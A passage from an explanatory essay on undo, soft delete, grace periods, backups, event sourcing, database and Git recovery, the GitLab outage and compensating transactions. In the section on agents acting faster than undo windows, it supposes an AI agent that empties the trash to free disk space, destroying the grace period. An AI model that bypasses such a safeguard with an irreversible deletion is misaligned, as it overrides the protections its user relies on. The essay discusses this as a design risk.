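| 20 s | 57% | 6.16 s | 25.16 s |
| 30 s | 60% | 6.30 s | 34.80 s |

With ordinary email, a 20-second delay is best. Going from 10 seconds to 20 averts 0.84 seconds of loss from errors and adds 0.5 from waiting, but the next ten seconds avert only 0.36. If every recipient is waiting, even the five-second delay causes slightly more loss than it averts. If each error causes ten times as much loss, the 30-second delay is the best in the table, and an even longer one might be better.

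For soft delete, the cost of waiting is mostly storage, so the window can be far longer. Suppose the share of errors that remain unnoticed shrinks by the same fraction each day, so that *F*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−w/τ), where τ is the average time people take to notice. If *pL* is greater than *k*τ, the cheapest window is

w* = τ ln(pL / kτ).

Suppose the photographer's software keeps each deleted folder at a cost of one cent a day. One deletion in a hundred is an error, each uncorrected error costs $1,000, and errors take ten days to notice on average. The best window is then 46 days. It rises to 69 days if an uncorrected error costs ten times as much, or to 78 days if people take twice as long to notice. The noticing time matters more here than the size of the loss, but unfortunately it is the quantity designers are least likely to know.

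The smooth curve also leaves out the many losses that people discover only at a particular event, such as when a couple orders prints or a company files its taxes. Suppose 80 percent of errors follow the curve above and the other 20 percent surface on day 180, when couples order prints. A 44-day window then costs $2.54 per deletion on average, a 90-day window costs $2.90, and a window that lasts through day 180 costs only $1.80. A designer who lengthened the window one week at a time would stop at about six weeks, because each added week over the next few months would catch almost no errors.

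It is better to keep the data until after the event that would reveal its loss. By that standard, AWS's 30-day maximum is too short for a key that a company uses once a year. AWS sensibly recommends disabling the key instead if there is any doubt. A disabled key doesn't work either, but the customer can re-enable it at any time. However, the customer keeps paying for the key, and it counts towards a quota.

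A grace period can also end with an event instead of after a fixed time. One reader of A List Apart suggested delaying each action until the user gives the next command. This works if she pauses after each deletion, but if she deletes ten folders in a row, she may have only a second to reconsider each. Another reader suggested collecting changes in a basket, like an online shop's, and carrying them out at a "checkout". The user can then take as long as she likes and see all the deletions together, although she may start clicking through the checkout out of habit too.

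### A countdown before Facebook posts

Social media posts are a natural place to try a delay, since friends may read a post within seconds. In a six-week trial with 28 Facebook users, Wang, Leon and colleagues (2014), in *A field trial of privacy nudges for facebook*, tested a reminder of who would see a post and a short delay before it was published. They studied how participants used these features, what they posted and what they said in surveys.

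The study found that the audience reminders could prevent unintended disclosures without much burden, but the delay could seem both helpful and annoying. Some participants thought the changes were unnecessary or too intrusive.

A smaller pilot in 2012 gives a better picture of how people used the delay. Wang, Leon and colleagues, in *From Facebook Regrets to Facebook Privacy Nudges*, report on 21 users, who spent an average of 11 days on the ordinary site and then 12 days with one of three changes:

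- Five profile pictures, chosen at random from the people who could see the post.
- A ten-second countdown after the user clicked Post, with buttons to post immediately, edit or cancel.
- The same countdown with an automatic comment, such as "Other people may perceive your post as negative."

In *Privacy Nudges for Social Media*, Wang, Leon and colleagues describe software that recorded even the text participants typed but never posted. One man in the countdown group typed "God damn. That's so cool man" and changed it to "Wow." He said he had cancelled several posts because the countdown made him realize they were unnecessary. He made over seven fewer posts a day, and his posts on sensitive topics fell from ten to none. However, a technical fault also blocked some posts during the study, and he complained that the application was "eating my posts", so the fault may explain part of the drop.

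Another man in the same group said he posted less because of the delay, but the logs showed no change. Others used the time to fix typos or improve their wording. Wang and colleagues write in their introduction that the logs showed no statistically significant effect, but they say in their methods section that they ran no statistical tests. With 21 people in three groups, tests would probably have revealed little anyway.

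Participants in the pilot preferred the countdown to the profile pictures, but they saw the pictures only a few times because of faults. The later trial is therefore a better guide to how the two compare. Its result also fits the evidence on prompts, which tend to help more when they supply a relevant fact than when they simply interrupt.

The pilot did not measure what share of mistaken posts the countdown caught. The researchers counted cancelled and edited posts, but many of those changes had nothing to do with regret. One person cancelled a link because her friends had already posted it. People can also skip the countdown by clicking a button to post immediately, and with long use that click could become as automatic as clicking OK in a confirmation dialog.

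Before the pilot, the same team had surveyed people about posts they regretted, and some of the answers are relevant to *F*. One respondent posted a complaint about a job interview and regretted it "the minute I pressed 'share'", remembering that some former employers were Facebook friends. A ten-second countdown might have been long enough to cancel that post. Another respondent accidentally uploaded a private video along with a video of her daughter's first steps. She found out the next day from the comments of friends, relatives and her husband's coworkers. Even a full day's delay might not have helped her, because nobody could have commented and alerted her to the mistake before Facebook published the video.

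### When nobody knows that something is pending

A grace period is useless if the people who would object don't hear about it. Some encryption keys come in pairs, with a public key that anyone can use to encrypt a message and a private key that decrypts it. AWS holds the private key, but a company may have given the public key to its business partners. When the company schedules the pair for deletion, the partners aren't notified and can keep encrypting messages with the public key. AWS's alarms can't detect this encryption because it happens outside AWS.

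After the deletion, nobody can read those messages unless the company created the key pair itself and still has the original. The potential loss grows during the waiting period because the partners keep adding messages. The cost model treats *L* as fixed, so it understates the risk of long windows in a case like this.

A pending key deletion can also go unnoticed because programs that depend on the key may keep working. Many AWS services encrypt data with a separate data key, which the main key protects. A service that has already unlocked its data key can run normally until it needs to unlock it again. If that happens on day 31, the first error appears when it is too late to cancel the deletion. AWS logs each scheduled deletion, but somebody has to read the entry in time to cancel it.

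People can also act as though a pending action were final. A salesman may phone a client to say that a contract is on its way, then click Undo. Or a photographer's assistant may create a new "Okafor wedding" folder while the old one is still in the trash, so restoring the old one causes a name conflict. The reader of A List Apart who proposed the basket warned that it becomes tricky when several users can update the same data.

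AWS prevents one such conflict when customers keep replicas of a key in several regions of the world. It won't start the waiting period for the primary key until it has deleted the last replica. Because each stage has a minimum wait, deleting them all takes at least two weeks.

### When waiting does harm

Soft delete doesn't immediately free disk space for a photographer who is running short, because the hidden pictures take up as much room as before. A company may delete an encryption key to make old customer records unreadable, but until the waiting period ends, anyone with the right permissions can cancel the deletion and read them.

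Copies of a key may survive even after the waiting period ends. Some customers store their keys in a dedicated cluster of security hardware, and AWS doesn't remove deleted keys from the cluster's backups. These customers have to find and delete the backups themselves.

Letting users end the grace period early would solve the privacy problem, but a hurried administrator or an intruder who wants to do lasting damage could use the same option. AWS doesn't let anyone choose a period shorter than seven days, which reduces both risks but also delays customers who have a good reason to hurry.

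Deferred execution also delays urgent actions. One reader of A List Apart objected that many people use email for time-sensitive business and would resent any delay. Soft delete is better here because its visible effect is immediate. For example, if a company learns that an outsider can use one of its keys, scheduling the key for deletion immediately blocks further use within AWS.

When only some actions are suspicious, a system can delay those and let the rest through. Suppose a fraudulent bank transfer costs £5,000, a one-day hold lets victims or the bank spot 30 percent of frauds, and each day of delay costs a customer £20 on average. If one transfer in 2,000 is fraudulent, holding every transfer prevents an average loss of 75p per transfer, far less than the £20 cost of the delay. But if the bank can identify a group in which one transfer in ten is fraudulent, holding only those prevents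 an average loss of £150 per transfer. Customers whose legitimate transfers fall into that group still have to wait, and one of them could lose a house because a payment was late.

### When an agent acts faster than the window

An AI agent can take many steps before a person notices the first one. If it acts every two seconds, it can take 15 more actions during Gmail's longest delay of 30 seconds. Suppose it emails a client the wrong price, reads the notice "Message sent", enters the price in the accounts and orders materials for the job. Cancelling the email in the thirtieth second doesn't undo the accounts entry or the order. If the user doesn't read the agent's summary until an hour later, *F* is zero for all of Gmail's settings.

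An agent may also end the grace period itself. Suppose the photographer tells her agent to free 50 gigabytes of disk space. It moves "Okafor wedding" to the trash, finds the disk as full as before, and empties the trash. Each step is reasonable given the last, but together they shorten the grace period from weeks to a few seconds. A minimum waiting period like AWS's would protect the pictures if the agent had no permission to bypass it, but the disk would stay full for another week.

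## Storing history so that earlier states can be restored

Soft delete can bring back a folder that the photographer or her agent deleted. It doesn't help if one of them edits 900 pictures and saves them over the originals, because it keeps only deleted files. The software can restore the originals only if it kept them or enough information to recompute them.

### Undo stacks, snapshots and logs

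An undo stack is a list of commands, each with instructions for reversing it. Suppose the photographer crops a picture, brightens it and converts it to black and white. The program puts each command on top of the stack. When she clicks Undo, the program reverses the top command, which restores the colors, and moves it to a second stack for Redo. If she then makes a new edit, most programs empty the redo stack.

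A program can't reverse some commands unless it has stored the earlier values. Suppose a command brightens an image by adding 10 to the value of every pixel, on a scale that ends at 255. A pixel at 250 rises only to 255, so subtracting 10 leaves it at 245. Converting an image to black and white discards its colors, so the program has to store them first. In *Event Sourcing*, the software engineer Martin Fowler (2005) gives a similar example with money. A program can reverse "add $10" by subtracting $10, but it can reverse "set the balance to $110" only if it stored the old balance.

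A programmer therefore has to work out an inverse for every command. The Salon columnist estimated that a program with undo for every action is usually at least three times as complex as one without, though the column gives no measurements.

An ordinary undo stack is also linear, so the photographer can't undo the crop without first undoing the two later edits. Even linear undo can confuse people. *Reflections on Undo*, a report that classifies undo schemes, describes undo in the text editor Emacs as often erratic.

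A snapshot is a copy of the whole state at one moment. Restoring one doesn't require a record of what each command did, so it works even when a bug has corrupted the data in some unknown way. The checkpoints that some coding agents save are also snapshots. But a snapshot taken at midnight can't restore the state at three the next afternoon, and going back to it discards every change made since midnight, including the ones worth keeping.

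The third method, replay, starts from an empty state or a snapshot and reapplies a log of changes up to the chosen moment. Replaying 10 million changes from an empty state at 10,000 a second takes about 17 minutes. With a snapshot every night and 20,000 changes a day, replay takes at most two seconds, so most systems that replay logs also take snapshots.

| Method | What it stores | Main cost | What it can restore |
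|---|---|---|---|
| Undo stack | Each recent command and how to reverse it | Writing an inverse for every command | Recent states, one step at a time |
| Snapshots | The whole state at certain moments | Storage, and the work done since the last snapshot | Only the states at those moments |
| Log replay | A starting state and every later change | A growing log, and time to replay it | Any state since the start of the log |

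### Event sourcing and a stock ledger

Most programs store only the current state. For example, a shipping company's program might store the port where each ship is now and overwrite it when the ship moves. With event sourcing, the program adds every change to the end of a log as an event, never overwrites it, and computes the current state from these events. In SE Radio's *Martin Dilger on Understanding Event Sourcing* (2026), Dilger gives the example of a program that stores a "case created" event for each new case, so that people can look up when it was created and by whom.

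Stored history helps with errors, as in the stock ledger of a shop that sells photo albums. On Wednesday, an employee records a delivery of 20 picture frames as albums. Somebody notices the mistake on Friday.

| Day | Event | Stock with a reversing event | Stock on replay without the wrong event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Receive 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Tuesday | Sell 5 | 35 | 35 |
| Wednesday | Receive 20 (wrong) | 55 | 35 |
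| Thursday | Sell 10 | 45 | 25 |
| Friday | Reverse Wednesday's event | 25 | 25 |

The shop can correct the ledger by adding a reversing event that subtracts 20. Accountants do much the same. Fowler regards an account as an example of event sourcing because its entries record every change to its value. The wrong entry stays in the log, so the shop can later see why nobody ordered more albums on Thursday.

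Alternatively, the program can discard the computed stock and replay every event except Wednesday's. Friday's correction is then unnecessary, and Thursday's stock figure is also right. The shop should still keep the wrong event and mark it as excluded, because deleting it would remove the record of why Thursday's figure was originally wrong.

Both methods give 25 here because the events only add and subtract. They can differ if an event sets a value. Suppose an employee counts the albums on Friday, finds 25 and records "set stock to 25". If someone reverses Wednesday's event on Saturday, the recorded stock falls to 5, because the count had already corrected the error. Replaying the history without Wednesday's event still gives 25.

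Replay can repeat effects outside the program. If the program orders more albums whenever stock falls below 30, every replay could send the supplier another order. Fowler's solution is to send all outside messages through a gateway, a piece of code that blocks them during replay. The gateway also blocks the order the shop should have placed on Thursday, so somebody has to decide whether to place it now. The program must also store the answers it received from outside. If it looked up an exchange rate on 5 December, a replay on 20 December must use that same rate.

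Unlike ordinary undo, replay can correct programmers' errors as well as users'. If the program miscalculated every sale for a month, a programmer can fix the code and replay the month's events. But Fowler says that many people find it awkward to package every change as an event, and that adding replay of corrected events to a finished program is very hard. If a company needs history only to show auditors, arc42's *Event Sourcing* recommends a plain log beside the ordinary database as the cheaper choice.

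### Returning a database to 5:14 on Tuesday

Many databases already keep a log of changes, mainly to recover from crashes. PostgreSQL, a widely used free database, records each change in a write-ahead log. After a crash, it replays the latest entries to restore its files to a consistent state.

PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* describes how an administrator can use the same log to reverse a mistake. The administrator copies the database files to make a base backup and sets the server to copy each piece of the log elsewhere once it is full. In the manual's example, somebody deletes a critical table at 5:15 on Tuesday evening and notices at noon on Wednesday. The administrator stops the server, restores the base backup, sets 5:14 on Tuesday evening as the recovery point and restarts the server, which then replays the log up to that time.

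The table is back, but nearly 19 hours of orders are lost, because this method restores every database on the server to the same moment. If she has a spare server, she can restore the old state there and copy only the missing table back.

She may also restore the database to the wrong moment. PostgreSQL therefore starts a new "timeline" after each recovery and numbers its log files separately, so they don't overwrite the old ones. As long as she keeps the archived files, she can go back to Wednesday morning in the original history or try several stopping points.

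The server normally copies a piece of the log to the archive only when the piece reaches 16 megabytes, so on a quiet database the latest changes may exist only on the server. The manual suggests forcing a copy every minute or so. The log also leaves out the configuration files, which administrators edit by hand.

### What Git keeps and what it never had

Programmers use Git to store successive versions of a project. Each saved version is a commit, and a branch is a name that points to the latest commit in a line of work.

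Git has two commands that people might call undo. `git revert` adds a new commit that reverses the effect of an earlier one. `git reset` moves the branch back to an earlier commit, which lets a programmer redo her work "without showing the undo in the history", in the words of Git's manual. With the option `--hard`, it also replaces the files she is working on.

Suppose a programmer has made five commits and resets her branch to the third. Git still has the last two, although they no longer appear in the branch's history. Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery* explains how to find them with the reflog, a private record of each commit she has worked from. She looks up the fifth commit there and creates a new branch that points to it. If the reflog is gone too, another command can search for commits that no branch leads to. Git's automatic cleanup removes such commits only when they are a few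 months old, so she has a long time to undo the reset.

But this applies only to committed work. If she edited a file all afternoon without committing it, a hard reset discards those edits, and Git has no copy to restore. Packt's *Other recommendations*, from a Git handbook, points out that Git can't distinguish an accidental hard reset from a deliberate one. It also advises saving current work before trying to recover lost commits, since a careless recovery can destroy more than the original error did.

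### An email system that could rewind

Database recovery and Git restore data, but if a faulty program processed that data, replaying its results will repeat the fault. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an email system built to solve this problem for administrators. If an administrator sets up a spam filter wrongly and it discards real messages for six hours, restoring last night's backup would remove the bad filter but also erase the day's messages.

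Their system recovers in three steps, which they call rewind, repair and replay. It first returns the whole server, including its operating system, to a snapshot from before the error. The administrator then fixes the filter or makes any other change she likes. Finally, the system repeats what users did after the snapshot and reprocesses the mail that arrived in that time, using the corrected filter.

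A separate program between the mail server and its users records each request before the server acts on it, so the log includes mail that the faulty server rejected. If someone deletes a message, the log stores an instruction to delete that message, identified by a permanent label, rather than a copy of the changed mailbox. The system uses the same code to run requests during ordinary operation and to replay them from the log, so programmers are likely to find bugs in that code before an emergency.

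Replay can change what users have already seen. For example, a corrected filter might remove a message that somebody has read. The system compares what each user saw the first time with the result of the replay. If a message has changed or disappeared, the system puts a note in the user's mailbox to apologize and explain. The note is compensation, since the user's reading of the message can't be undone. If a message appears that the user hadn't seen before, the system leaves it there.

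A user's later actions may have depended on what she saw. If she deleted a message because of its contents and replay changes those contents, the deletion may no longer be what she wants. The system then cancels the deletion, notifies her and lets her decide whether to delete the message.

Senders need different treatment because a sender who learns that her message failed may phone instead, and delivering it later could then cause confusion. The system tells her at once that delivery failed but that it will keep trying, and it typically waits four hours before reporting a final failure. If the administrator fixes the server in that time, the message arrives as normal.

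Brown and Patterson tested the system with simulated traffic from 10,000 users. It added delays ranging from 62 milliseconds for the simplest mail delivery to 484 milliseconds for a typical session of reading mail. The log needed an estimated 0.45 gigabytes a day per 1,000 users, excluding the effect of a bug that had more than doubled its size. A 120-gigabyte disk could hold about three weeks of logs for all 10,000 users.

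Recovery was slower. Rewinding took almost ten minutes because the researchers had to copy files. The storage equipment's built-in method took eight seconds, but it destroyed later snapshots and so could not be undone. Replay handled 8.8 requests a second, compared with 6.7 arriving at the busiest time. At that rate, replaying six busy hours of requests would take more than four and a half hours, while new mail waited.

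These costs seem acceptable for a rare emergency. The email-specific half of the code took one person about two months, less than Platt's remarks about the effort of implementing undo might suggest. But the experiment measured only the computers, and Brown and Patterson had not yet tested whether the tool would help administrators lose less mail or lead them to take more risks.

### The backups GitLab didn't have

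In 2017, GitLab, a company that hosts programmers' projects, needed to recover its main database. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how most of the company's recovery methods failed.

The company kept a standby copy of the database on a second server. That evening, heavy traffic caused the copy to fall behind, and engineers had to empty it and copy the main database again. The copying program seemed to hang. An engineer suspected that leftover files were the cause and tried to empty the standby's database directory again, but deleted the main server's directory by mistake. The engineer stopped the command within a second or two of noticing, but it had already deleted about 300 gigabytes.

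| Way to recover | What the engineers found |
|---|---|
| Standby copy | They had already emptied it |
| Daily backup file | No recent file existed |
| Daily disk snapshots | GitLab had not enabled them for the database servers |
| Archived write-ahead log | GitLab did not keep one |
| Snapshots for the test environment | One was almost 24 hours old, and another was about six hours old |

The daily backup had been failing because the backup program was version 9.2 and the database was version 9.6. The system emailed an alert for each failure, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked the required authentication. The failures went unnoticed because nobody was responsible for testing the backups.

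The six-hour-old snapshot existed only because an engineer happened to have made it by hand that afternoon to get fresh data for an experiment. Copying it back took around 18 hours because the test environment used cheap, slow disks. The programmers' code was stored separately and survived, but GitLab permanently lost about six hours of other changes, including an estimated 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

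Having several recovery methods provides less protection when their failures are connected. If each of the first four in the table had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing, all four would fail in only one emergency out of 10,000. But GitLab's failures were not independent. It had left the disk snapshots off because it trusted its other backups. Without an archived log, engineers had to repair the standby copy by hand, and that repair led to both the empty standby and the mistaken deletion.

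The earlier cost model assumed that undo always works when somebody notices an error in time. Let *s* be the share of attempted restorations that succeed. The average cost per action is then

p[ur + (1 − us)L].

With the earlier values, undo loses about 3.6 seconds per deletion if every restoration succeeds and 19.8 seconds if only half do, which is still less than the prompt's 30.8 seconds. A company that has never tried to restore its data doesn't know *s*, the share of restorations that succeed. At GitLab, *s* was zero for the daily backup.

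Even a successful restoration needed extra work. When GitLab copied data for testing, it removed webhooks (automatic messages to other services) so that tests couldn't trigger them, which is the same purpose Fowler's gateway serves. The restored site therefore had no webhooks until engineers recovered them from a second copy. They also increased the database's counters by 100,000 so that new items wouldn't reuse the IDs of lost ones.

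Afterwards, GitLab took snapshots every hour instead of every day, so an error at a random time would lose an average of 30 minutes of data instead of 12 hours. It planned to test automatically whether backups could be restored, to make someone responsible for this, and to show engineers more clearly which server they were using. It put better recovery ahead of blocking dangerous commands, because a safer delete command doesn't protect against a broken disk. That is reasonable, though blocking deletion of the live database would have saved 18 hours in this case.

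### The costs of keeping history

Storage costs grow for as long as a company keeps its log. A new base backup shortens replay and lets a PostgreSQL administrator delete older log files, but she can then no longer restore the database to a time before the oldest backup she keeps. Git's guide explains that a file committed by mistake can take up space indefinitely. If a programmer commits a 5-megabyte file and removes it in the next commit, everyone who copies the full project will still download it.

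Old events also have to remain readable. If the album shop opens a second warehouse, its new program may need a warehouse for each sale, which the old events don't include. A programmer has to write code that assigns them to the first warehouse, and keep that code for as long as anyone might replay them. Old rules have to be kept too. In Fowler's example, a company charges $10 before 18 November and $15 afterwards, so the program needs both prices to replay the year correctly.

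Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation can require a company to erase a customer's personal data, even from a log that it promised never to overwrite. Removing a file completely from Git means rewriting every commit since the file first appeared, asking all contributors to move their work to the new commits, and clearing the reflog. A designer who expects erasure requests can encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and delete the key when the customer asks, a technique called crypto-shredding. arc42 recommends testing that this makes the data unrecoverable from the log, the snapshots and any tables computed from them. But deleting a key can't be undone, even if an employee chose the wrong customer.

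An error can also destroy the record needed to reverse it, as with Norman's experimental text editor. "Append-only" usually describes how a program uses its log, and doesn't stop someone with access to the disk from deleting the file. PostgreSQL keeps its live log inside the database directory, so a command that wipes the directory also deletes the log. Git keeps the reflog inside the project's folder, where a single command can delete it.

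The remedy is to keep a copy where the same person can't change it. PostgreSQL's manual advises administrators to set up archiving so that it can't overwrite existing files, in case they accidentally send two servers' logs to one place. This doesn't prevent deletion, so the server's credential should also let it add files but not delete them. If GitLab had kept a working base backup and an archived log under such a credential, the engineer's command could not have affected either, and the company could probably have recovered all but the last few minutes of changes.

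## What undo cannot reach

Perfect backups let a company restore all the data on its own disks, but they can't make a customer forget an email. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), which proposes a way to classify the actions of AI agents, sets three conditions for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The person who wants it back must already have the authority to write it back without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

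### Losing one condition at a time

Suppose the photographer shrinks her 900 wedding pictures for a website and saves them over the originals. She owns the files and nobody else has looked at them, but no record of the discarded detail exists.

Jakub Roztočil lacked the authority to restore HTTPie's lost stars. Only GitHub could do that, and it declined, though it may well have had a record of them.

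The remaining condition fails if the photographer emails one couple's private gallery link to another client. She can immediately restore the gallery's exact earlier settings by disabling the link, but the client has still seen the pictures and may have saved some.

Taken literally, this condition would rule out restoring almost anything on a shared system, since a colleague who glances at a renamed folder has seen the change. Waghmare and Sufi avoid this by ignoring incidental notifications and asking only whether the change itself can be recovered. They treat deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message later, and admit that the boundary needs clearer guidance. It seems more useful to ask whether what the other person learned matters. It does for the private gallery, but usually not for the folder's name.

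### The output commit problem

Engineers who work on crash recovery have long dealt with effects outside the system. A long-running program can save checkpoints of its state and resume from the latest one after a crash. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (2002) that the outside world doesn't roll back with the program. A printer can't take back a character it has printed, and a cash machine can't recover the money it has dispensed.

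Suppose a bank's program saves a checkpoint when an account holds $500. The customer then withdraws $100, and the machine dispenses the cash, but the program crashes before saving the new balance. When the program restarts from the checkpoint, the account shows $500 again, though the customer still has the $100.

The output commit problem is how to prevent such contradictions. Before a program releases output, it must make sure it can recover the state from which it sent that output, whatever fails afterwards. The bank's program should therefore save the withdrawal before telling the machine to dispense the cash. This delays every output a little. The program must also save each input before processing it, because the customer may not be there to type it again.

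If the system crashes after saving a withdrawal but before dispensing the cash, the customer is left with a lower balance and no money. Jim Gray's *The Transaction Concept* (1981) describes numbering actions such as dispensing cash to remedy this. After a restart, the program can repeat the command, and the system discards it if the numbered action has already happened.

Unlike customers, programs can be rolled back, but rolling back one program can force others that exchange messages with it to roll back too. If a program returns to a time before it sent a message, the receiving program must return to a time before the message arrived, or it will have received a message that nobody sent. In the worst case, the rollbacks spread until every program is back at the beginning, which engineers call the domino effect.

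Solving the output commit problem ensures that the bank's records match the cash it dispensed, but not that the customer gets the amount she intended. If she types $400 instead of $100, the program will safely record the $400 request and then dispense $400.

Gray's treatment of irreversible steps is more useful against errors of this sort. A transaction is a group of steps that either all take effect or none do, and it "commits" when the changes become final. Gray calls a step "real" if nobody can undo it, and says the system must defer real steps until the transaction commits. Until then, cancelling only means reversing the other steps and discarding the list of deferred ones. Gray thought at least one transaction in a hundred would fail because of a data-entry or authorization error, even with reliable computers. Deferral makes those failures harmless, but only if a person or an automatic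 check detects the error before the transaction commits.

### Sagas and a trip with a non-refundable fee

Deferral works well for transactions that take a second or two, but arranging a trip can take days. In Gray's example of a travel agent, each booking with an airline or hotel is a finished transaction for that company, so the agent can't abort it. The agent has to run a compensating transaction, such as cancelling the reservation.

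Long transactions are also a nuisance inside a single database, because they tie up data that shorter ones need. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, and letting other transactions run in between. The database system guarantees that either every step succeeds or compensating transactions amend the part that has already run. The compensating transactions run in reverse order, according to *The Saga Pattern*, an article in the programming newsletter The Main Thread. If steps *T*₁ and *T*₂ succeed and *T*₃ fails, the system runs *C*₂ to compensate for *T*₂, and then *C*₁ to compensate for *T*₁. The reverse order makes sense because a later step may depend on an earlier one.

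Suppose the photographer books a trip to a wedding abroad. Her $400 flight includes a $60 non-refundable fee, and her $300 hotel is fully refundable. She also needs a rental car, but none is available.

| Step | Amount she has paid, less refunds |
|---|---|
| Book the flight (*T*₁) | $400 |
| Book the hotel (*T*₂) | $700 |
| Try to book a car (*T*₃) and fail | $700 |
| Cancel the hotel (*C*₂), which refunds $300 | $400 |
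| Cancel the flight (*C*₁), which refunds $340 | $60 |

The saga has worked as intended, but the photographer has lost $60. The airline and the hotel still have her details, and a traveller who wanted her seat may have booked another flight. If she later finds a car and rebooks the same flight after its price has risen to $450, she will lose another $50.

Changing the order of the steps would have avoided most of this. Suppose the car booking fails one time in ten and the hotel booking one time in twenty, independently. If she books the flight first, she loses the fee in 14.5 percent of attempts, or $8.70 on average. If she books the flight last, she never pays the fee for a trip that falls through, because she can cancel the car and the hotel for free if the flight is full. The same reasoning applies to Gray's real steps. Reordering helps less if two of the bookings have non-refundable fees,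 because she has to make one of them first.

Compensation can leave behind much more than a fee. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) gives the example of a customer who returns goods to a shop. The purchase may have prompted the shop to order more stock and add the customer to its mailing list. The shop's policy determines whether it cancels the order, removes the customer from the list, and pays a refund or gives store credit. A programmer has to settle these questions for each kind of purchase, because the shop can't restore yesterday's database while other customers are buying things.

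Korth and colleagues judge a compensation, such as a refund, by comparing its result with what would have happened without the purchase. Many ordinary refunds are incomplete by this standard, though customers and shops accept them every day. The standard still helps identify lasting effects that nobody decided to keep, such as the customer's name on the mailing list.

A compensating step can also fail, for example because the hotel's cancellation page is down. Korth and colleagues require that once a system has started compensating, it must finish. Gray suggests that the last resort can be a compensating transaction that only sends a person the message "Help, I can't handle this". That person may then have to phone the hotel and perhaps pay for the first night.

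In The Register's *Deconstructing databases with Jim Gray* (2006), Gray thought that a quarter of a century of research had found nothing much better than running a new transaction that reverses the old one's effects as far as possible. Nobody can un-drill a hole in a piece of metal, and aborting a missile launch means destroying the missile.

### When other people have built on the error

If a photographer restores yesterday's version of a wedding album to remove an ugly page, she also erases the captions her assistant wrote this morning. Waghmare and Sufi saw the same loss of later work in tests where somebody edited a file after an agent had changed it.

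A user may want to undo one change and keep another. In *Giving undo attention*, Abowd and Dix (1992) studied this problem in editors that several people use at once. Dix explains it in *Moving Between Contexts* with two users, Alison and Brian. Alison makes a change, Brian makes another, and then Alison presses Undo. "Global undo" would reverse Brian's change because it was the latest, but Alison probably wants "local undo", which reverses her own.

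Local undo has a clear meaning if the two changes commute, which means that they give the same result in either order. If *s* is the original document, *a* is Alison's change and *b* is Brian's, the condition is

doit(*a*, doit(*b*, *s*)) = doit(*b*, doit(*a*, *s*)),

where "doit" applies a change to a document. The editor can then pretend that Alison's change came last and reverse it. Additions and subtractions commute, which is why subtracting 20 corrected the album shop's stock. Setting the stock to a counted figure doesn't commute with them.

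Undo is harder in text because each insertion moves everything after it. In Dix's example, a sentence about Alison and Brian has a gap after each "is". Alison inserts "beautiful" after position 24, and Brian inserts "adorable" after position 10, which gives "Alison is adorable and Brian is beautiful." If the text editor undoes Alison's change by deleting the nine characters after position 24, the sentence becomes "Alison is adorable and Beautiful." Because Brian's insertion moved her word eight characters along, the text editor has to delete the nine characters after position 32 instead.

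Some changes can't be undone separately. Suppose Alison draws a box and Brian colors it blue. His change depends on the box, so undoing her drawing would discard his work too. Prakash and Knister (1992) point out that the same problem arises when people interleave their edits in one passage of text.

This problem can also affect a single user who notices an error only after making changes that linear undo would have to reverse first. Berlage (1994), in *A selective undo mechanism for graphical user interfaces based on command objects*, proposed undoing an earlier command without undoing the later ones, by applying its reverse to the current state, but only "if that is meaningful". The blue box shows why he needed this condition.

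Designers can make such conflicts rarer by dividing a document into separate objects or by locking the part that somebody is editing, but a lock makes Brian wait while Alison decides what to do with her box. Dix also says the formal analysis confirmed that "some nasty cases will always remain".

Abowd and Dix therefore came to see undo as a user's goal that the system should support, not just a command for programmers to implement. An editor that can't safely reverse Alison's change could at least highlight the words she added and let her decide which ones to delete. This is slower than pressing Undo, but she can ask Brian first.

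### Errors that come to light too late

Recovery can begin only when somebody recognizes the error. Dix, Finlay and colleagues distinguish backward from forward recovery in their textbook *Human-Computer Interaction*. In backward recovery, the user returns to an earlier state, while in forward recovery she accepts the current state and works towards the one she wants. The longer an error goes unnoticed, the more likely it is that only forward recovery is still possible.

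An error becomes harder to undo as other changes come to depend on it. A wrong price in a catalogue is easy to correct on the first morning, but a month later it may be in dozens of invoices. Suppose each later change to a shared document has an independent 2 percent chance of depending on an error. The chance that none of them does is 82 percent after ten changes and 13 percent after a hundred.

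Backups and logs also expire. Suppose the photographer's studio keeps each nightly backup for 30 days, and her assistant shrinks the original wedding pictures by mistake on 1 March. Every backup from that night on contains the small versions, and by the end of March the studio has deleted the last one with the originals. When the couple orders a large print in May, the studio's 30 backups all work, but none contains the originals.

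A test like the one GitLab planned would not have revealed this problem, because each backup restores exactly what it recorded. Overwriting the pictures was reversible in March, but that does not help the photographer in May, who has lost the originals as completely as if the studio had never made a backup.

Keeping every nightly backup for a year would have saved the pictures, but it would have required storing 365 copies. The studio could instead keep 19 copies: the last seven nightly backups and one from the end of each of the last 12 months. The February backup would still contain the originals in May. However, the studio would lose pictures that somebody added and ruined between two monthly backups, unless someone noticed within a week.

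Even without a backup, the photographer may be able to get the photos back from someone else. If she sent the couple full-size copies in February, she can ask for those, and the loss is embarrassing but not permanent.

### The same command with different consequences

Waghmare and Sufi place actions on a five-level scale that runs from no effect to irreversible. A scale fits the evidence better than dividing actions into reversible and irreversible, but the same command can fall at several points on it. Suppose the photographer emails a client a quote of $200 when she meant $2,000.

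| State of the email | What the photographer can still do |
|---|---|
| Gmail is still holding it | Cancel it, so that the client never sees the price |
| The client has read it but not replied | Send a correction and apologize |
| The client has accepted the offer | Ask to renegotiate, or do the work for $200 |
| The client has also cancelled another photographer | Do the work for $200, or leave the client with nobody |

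Gray's division of steps by type works better inside a database than it does for the photographer, because the database system controls the data and can hide changes from other users until a transaction commits, while she has no such control over her client.

The type of command is still a useful first guess, since emails reach outsiders far more often than renamed folders do. But software that must choose a safeguard before emailing a price quote can't predict whether the client will read it in a minute or next week. A cautious designer would therefore assume the client will read it immediately, and have the software check the price before the email goes out.

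## What people catch when they approve an AI agent's actions

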